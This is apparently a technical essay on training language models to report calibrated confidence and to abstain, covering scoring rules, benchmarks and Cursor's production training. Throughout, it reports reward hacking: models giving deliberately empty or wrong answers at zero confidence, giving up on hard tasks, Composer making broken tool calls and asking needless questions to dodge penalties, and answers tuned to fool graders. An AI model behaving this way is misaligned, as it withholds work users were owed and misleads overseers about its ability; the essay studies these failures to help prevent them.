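Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two supplied paragraphs. With a correctness reward, the model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly but almost always reported confidence between 90% and 100%. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its reported confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, training barely changed the average accuracy, but the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

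Training does not necessarily create the overconfidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with a smaller Qwen model that got 25% of problems right on a mathematics dataset called BigMath, with an average reported confidence of 95%. After training with a correctness reward, it got 67% right with an average confidence of 99%. The gap shrank from 70 points to 32 only because accuracy improved. These reports do not count as gaming under the practical test, since the reward does not depend on the reported confidence. The same habit would count as gaming under one of the reward models that Leng and colleagues studied, which reward high confidence.

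Group normalisation can add to the problem. Tan and colleagues cite a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that GRPO's division by the standard deviation biases a model towards overconfidence. Tan and colleagues leave the division out, as do Damani and colleagues.

### When a wrong answer pays

Training on the Brier score, the obvious remedy, works only if the agent can't choose how likely it is to be right. With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected Brier reward of −0.21. If the agent instead writes something certain to be wrong and reports a confidence of 0, it scores exactly 0, the highest possible reward. This deliberate failure scores better than even an honest attempt with a 95% chance of success, which has an expected reward of −0.05.

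After training a model for accuracy, Damani and colleagues continued training it on the Brier score alone. The model produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero on all seven datasets, including HotpotQA. Its calibration error was also zero, a perfect score that would have hidden the failure from anyone measuring only calibration. When the training adjusted only the part of the output that discusses and states confidence, not the reasoning or the answer, accuracy held at 62.0%.

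Damani and colleagues' main proposal is to add the correctness reward to the Brier reward. If k is the weight on the Brier term, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

p − k × p(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp)

At a weight of 1 this is p², and at a weight of 2 it is p(2p − 1). The table compares these rewards for an agent that tries its best and reports its true chance of being correct. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every column.

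| Chance of being correct | Correctness only | Brier only | Correctness + Brier, weight 1 | Correctness + Brier, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

At a weight of 1, an agent always does better by trying than by giving up. At a weight of 2, it does better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With a 30% chance, for example, its expected reward from trying is −0.12. This gaming can be hard to notice because the agent still answers the questions it finds easy.

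The weight of 1 also has a drawback that the proof of its safety doesn't cover. Under the correctness reward, raising the chance of success on a hard question from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.10. Under the combined reward, the same improvement adds only 0.03, while an improvement from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The combined reward never gives an agent an incentive to fail, but it gives much less incentive to improve on questions the agent usually gets wrong.

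### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with a reported confidence of c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward *non-hackable* if honest reports give the highest expected reward and a better chance of being correct never lowers that expectation. A reward meets this standard exactly when three conditions hold:

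1. At every c, the slopes of f and g balance: c × f′(c) = −(1 − c) × g′(c).
2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as high as g(c).

If an agent with a true chance c of being right slightly exaggerates its confidence, it gains a little when it is right and loses a little when it is wrong. The first condition makes these cancel out on average. Together with the second condition, this makes an honest report at least as good as any other.

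The third condition removes the incentive to fail. An honest agent's expected reward changes with its chance of success p at the rate f(p) − g(p). The second condition makes this gap smallest at the lowest confidence, so if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at that confidence, it does so at every confidence.

The third condition also makes a proposed reward easy to check. For correctness plus a Brier term of weight k, f(c) is 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) is −kc². At zero confidence these are 1 − k and 0, so the reward is safe only if k is 1 or less. A reward of 1 for correctness alone also passes, but only weakly, because the agent can report any confidence without changing its reward.

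The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails because no fixed bonus for correctness can make up for its penalty on a correct answer given with very low confidence. The reward is ln(c) for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and ln(c) falls without limit as c approaches zero. A developer can still use the logarithmic score by setting a minimum for the reported confidence. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest possible report counted as 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. With that minimum, a logarithmic term with a weight of about 0.19 is safe.

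The theorem is also linked to penalties for wrong answers. Tan and colleagues show that every safe reward is a weighted mix of quizzes with different answering thresholds, plus a constant bonus. The section on abstention explains this.

### Where the predicted gaming appeared

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Google's Gemma 4 (E2B). Only the first was trained on all four datasets. BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA is the dataset that Damani and colleagues used, and HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the supplied sources from each question. Easy questions lose two irrelevant sources, medium ones lose one relevant source, and hard ones lose both, so the model can answer a hard question only from what it already knows. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 after training with four of the rewards:

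| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath-103K, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
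| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA, all hard | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

At a weight of 1, the Brier reward gave results within about 2 percentage points of those from the correctness reward in every case. At a weight of 2, the model stopped trying to answer on DeepMath-103K. On HotpotQA-Modified it gave up more often on hard questions, losing 54% of its correct answers on those and 16% on easy ones. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic reward did more damage, as the theory predicts, because trying to answer lowers the expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

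But at a weight of 2, there was no sign of gaming on BigMath or the original HotpotQA. The HotpotQA result is less surprising, because the model got about 65% of those questions right, well above the 50% at which trying starts to earn more reward than giving up. On hard BigMath problems, it got only 32% right and still kept trying. The theorem describes which behaviour would earn the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. To give up selectively, a model has to fail deliberately some of the time during training and distinguish hopeless questions from hard but possible ones. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when this happens.

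Damani and colleagues found the same inconsistency with the logarithmic reward. In a toy task, their model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic term added to the correctness reward, the model gave an invalid answer on nearly every question and scored zero. With the Brier term, it got 34.4% right. Yet on HotpotQA the logarithmic version reached 59.5%, slightly below the Brier version's 62.1%. They suspect the outcome depends on both the data and the model's size.

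The results for Qwen 3 are also mixed. On HotpotQA-Modified, a judge model found that Qwen 3 declined to answer 6% of the hard questions after correctness-only training, 25% with a Brier weight of 1, 53% with a weight of 2 and 66% with the logarithmic reward. The 25% rate is consistent with the theorem because the rate before training was 27% and there was little pressure to change it. At a weight of 1, answering a question with a 5% chance of success adds only 0.0025 to the expected reward. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 3 declined fewer than 1% of questions under either hackable reward. Its accuracy was 79% with the logarithmic reward and 45% with the correctness reward, but many of its responses had formatting errors, so these figures are weak evidence about the rewards.

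A safe reward can also lead to low accuracy in practice. Tan and colleagues tested a *Brier-log hybrid* that meets all three conditions and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 got 26% of problems right with this reward, compared with 42% with the correctness reward. This may be partly because the hybrid gives even less reward than the Brier reward for an honest attempt at a hard question, about 0.05 at a 30% chance of success.

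### How much calibration improves

On BigMath, the weight-1 Brier reward cut the gap between Qwen 2.5's average confidence and its accuracy from 32 points to 2. But the average hides larger errors: the model was underconfident by 9 points on easy problems and overconfident by 19 on hard ones, where users most need a warning. On HotpotQA, it remained overconfident by 12 points overall.

Damani and colleagues tested what caused the improvement in their own experiments. Their method changes two things, because the model receives the combined reward and also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. They removed each in turn:

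| Training reward | Writes an analysis? | Accuracy | Tokens | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness | Yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Combined | No | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Combined | Yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the combined reward. Asking a model trained for correctness to analyze its doubts more than doubled the length of its responses and hardly changed its calibration. With the combined reward, the analysis added 136 tokens and cut the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03, so the extra length was useful. A model that must answer briefly can skip the analysis and keep most of the improvement.

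The improvement was smaller on mathematics, where the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and it varied between models. On HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Models trained with the combined reward still gave inconsistent confidence estimates on unfamiliar datasets. When they answered the same question several times and gave different answers, their confidences often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

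Results from a single dataset can mislead in the other direction. The model trained for correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, because it reported 85% to 100% confidence on everything and happened to get about 90% of those questions right.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and took a vote weighted by reported confidence, which was more accurate than a simple majority vote. This is safe for a model that has finished training. But if developers then trained the model to win such votes, they would be rewarding high confidence itself, and the model would again have an incentive to exaggerate.

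### Correctness or commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's reported confidence mainly reflects its readiness to stand by its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is correct. In the experiments, a model answered a question and reported its confidence, without knowing that a second step would follow. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know".

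Kumaran tested eight models, counting Qwen 3 235B twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. The models' confidence reports predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Kumaran also looked at the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options as they chose one. These predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

That difference alone does not prove the point. Suppose a model reports its true chance of being correct on each answer and shows every answer above 50%. Its reports then predict its decisions perfectly, but an answer it reports at 60% will be wrong four times in ten. Kumaran therefore removes from the reports whatever the answer probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted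 correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B also support this. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity just after the model had answered, before it saw the second question, could predict the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. A similar classifier for correctness reached only about 0.66.

The argument assumes that answer probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. This is less plausible for models that reason in writing, because much of their uncertainty is spread across the reasoning. For those models, reported confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

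Kumaran's findings are a good reason not to read an ordinary model's "90%" as a 90% chance of being correct. They are weaker evidence about models trained with a proper scoring rule, since the study used existing models without further training. Such training ties reported confidence more closely to correctness. Compared with correctness-only training, it raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment and from 0.53 to 0.82 in Tan and colleagues' BigMath experiment. But neither team gave its models a later decision to make, so part of the reported number may still reflect commitment. Running Kumaran's two-step test before and after such training would show how much.

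### When the grader is wrong

All of these rewards count an answer as correct if the grader accepts it, so the p in the formulas is the probability of acceptance. A proper scoring rule trains the agent to report that probability.

Suppose an agent gets half of a set of questions right, and the grader accepts all the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The grader accepts 80% of the answers overall, so the agent gets the highest reward by reporting 80% confidence. A calibration test with the same grader would show no error, although the agent is overconfident by 30 points.

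The agent may also be able to choose between answers. If the grader would accept a plain, correct answer 70% of the time and a polished, wrong one 80% of the time, the combined rewards are 0.49 and 0.64. The proof that the reward encourages the best answer still holds, but "best" now means most likely to convince the grader. Displaying confidence can then increase the reward again, and the agent's reported confidence rises with it. With graders like the hurried people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, an agent could learn to mislead them while reporting high confidence.

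Random grading errors do less harm. If a checker reverses one verdict in ten, it accepts 86% of the answers from an agent that is right 95% of the time, and 14% from one that is right 5% of the time. This moves honest confidence reports towards 50%, but the agent has nothing to exploit unless it can predict the errors.

Both teams tried to make grading reliable, mostly by using questions with short answers. Damani and colleagues found that errors by the automatic checker could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. On HotpotQA they required an exact match with the reference text, which rejects correct answers worded differently. Tan and colleagues accepted a HotpotQA answer if enough of its words overlapped with the reference. They removed yes-or-no questions from DeepMath-103K, partly because such questions often need a proof and a lucky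 guess would pass without one.

A single probability of being correct can't describe a longer answer, such as a page of medical advice, which may contain eight true claims and two false ones. Tan and colleagues mention a method that attaches a confidence to each sentence and scores the sentences separately. That method requires reliably judging whether each sentence is true, which is much harder than checking a numerical answer.

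## Abstention that raises the score

An agent that doubts its answer can report low confidence in it or withhold it. *Abstention* means declining to give an answer or take an action, either openly or in effect. *Coverage* is the share of tasks the agent does answer or act on, so an agent that answers 80 of 100 questions has 80% coverage. Abstention spares users some errors, and developers often want more of it. But it also excludes the agent's hardest tasks from the score, which can raise the score without helping anyone.

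### Forms of abstention

A heavily hedged answer is harder to classify than a plain "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes an example of such an answer in the instructions for its grading model. Asked who came up with a thought experiment in philosophy, a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the instructions class the answer as not attempted. If such answers counted as correct, a model could list several candidates and get credit for whichever was right.

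An agent can also avoid answering by asking a question. A question helps when the request is ambiguous, but only postpones the work when the request is clear. An agent that uses tools can issue a malformed command that the software cannot run. The task then produces no result, and some scoring systems don't record a failure. The deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence in the previous section were also disguised abstention.

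An agent that picks its own tasks can abstain without leaving any trace. If it takes only the easy bugs from a queue and attempts them all, the bugs it skipped aren't counted as abstentions. To detect this, developers have to measure coverage against all the tasks it could have taken.

In an office-work test that Artificial Analysis also runs, an agent can call a tool to abandon the task. The instructions limit the tool to impossible tasks and include the line "Do not use it to escape difficulty." If developers trained an agent on such tasks, its behaviour would depend less on that line than on the reward for abandoning a task.

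### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, the *error penalty*. An agent with a probability p of being correct then has an expected reward for answering of

p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ), the *answering threshold*:

| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
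| 9 | 90% |

Only the ratio of loss to gain matters. For the invented judge in the first section, that ratio was 3 to 2, so λ was 1.5, which gives the 60% threshold found there. The rule is often called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on pattern recognition examined the trade-off between errors and rejected inputs.

Developers can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t, the agent should answer when p is above t. Subtracting t from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − t gives the first scheme, with λ = t/(1 − t). A reward of 0.75 for abstaining therefore creates the same incentive as an error penalty of 3.

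*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats this reward for abstaining as the value of whatever happens afterward, such as passing the question to a human expert or a stronger model. The right threshold therefore depends on the fallback as well as the harm an error would do. An agent should decline more readily if an expert is available than if the user will get no answer.

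The threshold also explains Tan and colleagues' result that every safe reward for reported confidence is a mix of quizzes. Suppose a quiz gives a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An agent with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − t for answering, so it gains on average by answering only when p is above t. Suppose the agent reports a confidence c, and a program enters its answer in every quiz with a threshold below c. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is c − c²/2 for a correct answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 2c − c² and −c², which is the correctness reward plus a Brier term of weight 1. An agent that exaggerates its confidence is entered in quizzes where it loses on average, and one that understates it misses quizzes where it would gain. Other safe rewards weight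 the thresholds unevenly.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for errors, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. The paper compares a model that admits uncertainty and never invents an answer with an otherwise identical one that guesses when unsure. Suppose both know 60 answers out of 100, and the second guesses the other 40 with a 10% chance of success on each. The second model ranks higher because it scores 64 on average, with 36 errors, while the first scores 60 with none.

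*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, proves in general that abstaining is never the best response. Whatever the agent believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being accepted, while an abstention has none. The paper also examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's rubric could score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

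Both papers argue that models will always be unsure about some things. A model learns spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but no pattern predicts the birthday of someone the text mentions once or never. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training can teach it to decline such questions, but it then loses points on accuracy.

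The 2026 paper illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions first without mentioning the scoring, and then with a note that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure. The last column applies an error penalty of 1 to the published percentages:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at λ = 1 |
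|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

Without the note, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. With the note, which gave both models a reason to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its lower accuracy on the first run was due to its abstentions, not to weaker knowledge.

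The proof about scores is sound. The further claim that such scores keep models guessing depends on how developers choose and tune models. The claim is plausible, and most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, where they could observe this process. But neither paper reports an experiment that trains the same model under two grading rules to measure the effect.

### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. Stating the penalty matters because some errors do more harm than others. Inventing the load limit of a lift, for instance, is more harmful than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

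To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues used a simple method of reducing errors. A model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without this consistency check and with it:

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | λ = 1, scoring not stated | λ = 1, scoring stated |
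|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With an error penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. The penalty alone therefore reverses the developer's incentive. Stating the penalty also led the models to adjust their behaviour, which raised Grok 4's score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22.

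Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the prompt stated a penalty of zero. But in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result is not evidence about abstention.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, with one exception, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold, and that three grades leave no room for a reply such as "I would guess". Their experiments also use models that were already trained. Training an agent with an error penalty brings other problems, which the next section covers.

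### Honest and strategic abstention

Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks. It has a 90% chance of success on 50 of them and a 40% chance on the rest. It can attempt everything or skip the hard half:

| | Attempts everything | Skips the hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Successes | 65 | 45 |
| Failures | 35 | 5 |
| Accuracy on attempts | 65% | 90% |
| Score at λ = 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Score at λ = 1/3 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

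The hard tasks add 20 successes and 30 failures, so attempting them changes the score by 20 − 30λ. The change is zero when λ is 2/3, which corresponds to a threshold of 40%.

If an error harms users as much as a correct answer helps them (λ = 1), skipping the hard half is honest and useful. A pharmacist checking doses might set λ even higher. A programmer who can test and discard a bad patch in seconds might set it at 1/3, and would lose 10 points' worth of help if the agent skipped those tasks. If the agent had still been trained with λ = 1, skipping them would be *strategic abstention*, which protects the score on tasks where an attempt would have served the user better. The agent might write the same words in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart from a transcript without also knowing the agent's chance of success and how much an error would harm the user.

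Accuracy on attempts is the easiest of these scores to game, since skipping any task with a below-average chance of success raises it. Davidov and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a model's internal activity as it writes and predict whether the answer will be correct. The model stops when the prediction falls below the value of abstaining. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abandoned 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, but on 1,000 problems that means 64 correct answers instead of 160.

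The classifier is still valuable, because at the same coverage the methods Davidov and colleagues compared it with reached only 34% accuracy, or 34 correct answers per 1,000 problems. Two agents can decline equally often but differ greatly in how well they choose which problems to answer, so evaluations need to report both coverage and accuracy.

### The forced-answer test

Developers can check whether an agent abstains too often by making it attempt the tasks it declined. They record each abstention while the agent works normally, then rerun those tasks without the option to abstain and grade the attempts on true quality. They compare the success rate with the users' threshold, which is the rate above which users would rather have an attempt than an abstention. In the example, the agent would succeed on about 20 of the 50 tasks it skipped, or 40%, so it abstains too often for users with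 a threshold of 25% but not for those with a threshold of 50%.

The SimpleQA comparison can serve as a rough version of this test, although Kalai and colleagues ran it for another purpose. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess cut its non-answers by 61.7 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the new attempts were correct. Declining those questions was better for any user with a threshold above 9%, so most of these abstentions look honest.

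A group of declined tasks with an average success rate of 9% may still include a few that the agent would nearly always get right. Sorting the tasks by difficulty, or by the agent's reported confidence, would help find them.

Each form of abstention needs its own version of the test. If the agent hedges, the developers can demand a single answer. If it asks a needless question, a simulated user can tell it to use its best judgement. If it issues a malformed command, the system can return the error and require a valid command. If it picks its own tasks, the developers can assign some at random.

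The forced attempts are only informative if the agent tries to succeed. An agent that has learned to avoid certain tasks may also do them carelessly, which would make its refusals look justified. A high success rate shows that the agent could often have completed the tasks it declined, but not why it declined them. To find out why, developers can change the reward for abstaining and retrain the agent, as in the practical test for gaming.

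### Two production cases at Cursor

The company Cursor makes a code editor and trains its models on how users respond to the models' output. One model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Poor suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could predict the next edit, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

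0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore make a suggestion when the chance of success is above 25%, the threshold its designers chose. The penalty for an error is a third of the reward for success, the same ratio as λ = 1/3. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model had made 1,000 suggestions with a 30% acceptance rate, the new one would make 790, with about 303 accepted instead of 300 and 487 rejected instead of 700. The reduction was almost entirely in suggestions that users did not want, so this looks like honest abstention, as far as acceptance measures usefulness. The model may also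 have become better at predicting edits, so abstention may not explain the whole improvement.

Cursor had more trouble with Composer, its agent for carrying out programming requests. Cursor turns users' responses to Composer into rewards and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways the agent learned to avoid bad scores.

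The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded training examples that contained a broken call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the negative reward. Broken calls weren't rewarded directly, but training made the failed attempts that stayed in the data less likely, and broken calls presumably gained some of the lost probability. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

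In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too often, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring that share and changed the reward to stabilise it. The post doesn't give the new formula.

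Tab's silence and Composer's questions both avoided a penalty, but they affect users differently. A programmer who sees no suggestion from Tab keeps typing. Someone who has asked Composer for an edit is waiting for it, so an unnecessary question delays them. A reward of zero for abstaining can therefore be right for Tab but too high for Composer.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when real users supply the reward. An agent that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempt at gaming effectively becomes a bug report. They say this depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases it didn't. The broken calls may well have annoyed users, but the training system discarded those examples. The post credits Cursor's monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the problem with the questions.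 Users can report bad work they see, but they are less likely to notice and report that an agent never attempted a good edit.

The evidence comes from Cursor's own account. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, and the mechanisms fit the arithmetic above. But Cursor doesn't say how often Composer broke its calls or how quickly each fix worked, and it couldn't report gaming it didn't notice. Cursor also reports that a test of Composer 1.5 raised the persistence of edits by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Avoiding risky edits could improve both figures, so they are more informative alongside the share of requests that led to an edit.

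### A test on which silence scores zero

AA-Omniscience was designed to discourage guessing. Its original version has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, and the models cannot look anything up. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero, so λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

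A model that declined every question would score 0. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results, because only three had more correct answers than wrong ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest lowering the penalty for wrong answers to 0.5. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, for a score of about −10. With the lower penalty, it would score about +14.

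None of the 36 models attempted fewer than 42% of the questions, but a later one, MiniCPM5-1B, declined the vast majority. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported a score of −1 for this small Chinese model, while models of similar size scored between −70 and −89. MiniCPM5-1B probably could not have answered most of the declined questions correctly. A score of −89 means that at most 5.5% of the answers were correct, so a model of this size has little to gain from guessing. A forced-answer test on MiniCPM5-1B itself would be better evidence.

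Its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored −12, lower than if it had abstained on every question. Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model, got 16% right but guessed far more and scored −53. These figures imply that MiniCPM5-2B answered about 20% of the questions wrongly and Qwen about 69%. Qwen would therefore be the better choice only for a user who penalizes a wrong answer by less than about 0.16 of the credit for a right one.

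Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, and its name is easy to misread. It is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. Three invented models, each with 100 questions, show how it behaves:

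| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Main score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, sometimes guesses | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 50% |
| Knows little, seldom guesses | 20 | 8 | 72 | 12 | 10% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The first model has five times the hallucination rate of the second but makes only two more errors. The model that never answers has a perfect hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B once had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%.

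The current edition of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, after Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. In late October 2026, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* ranked that Google model first on the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, now leads with a main score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It therefore rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but the rate doesn't show whether it declines questions it could have answered.

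A fall in the hallucination rate is more informative when accuracy holds steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, at maximum effort, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy, so Astra had not simply stopped answering.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, can reward a model for declining to answer. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declines every question scores 5 of these 15 points, while one that answers every question and is right 40% of the time scores 4.

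A correct answer can even lower the score. With Claude Fable 5.2's rounded figures, the two parts of the formula contribute 7.9 and 2.14 points, or 10.04 in total. Suppose the model correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise to 80%. Wrong answers would still make up 12% of all questions, but the share not answered correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so the hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The total would fall to 10.00.

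## Training agents with penalties for wrong answers

An agent that knows its chance of being correct and always picks the option with the higher expected score follows the answering threshold exactly. Training doesn't produce such an agent directly, because each change to the policy is based on a few sampled replies and affects the replies to other questions. A penalty that suits a rational agent can therefore produce the wrong behavior in training. Some models trained with such penalties learned to decline the questions they were likely to get wrong, while others stopped answering altogether.

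### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

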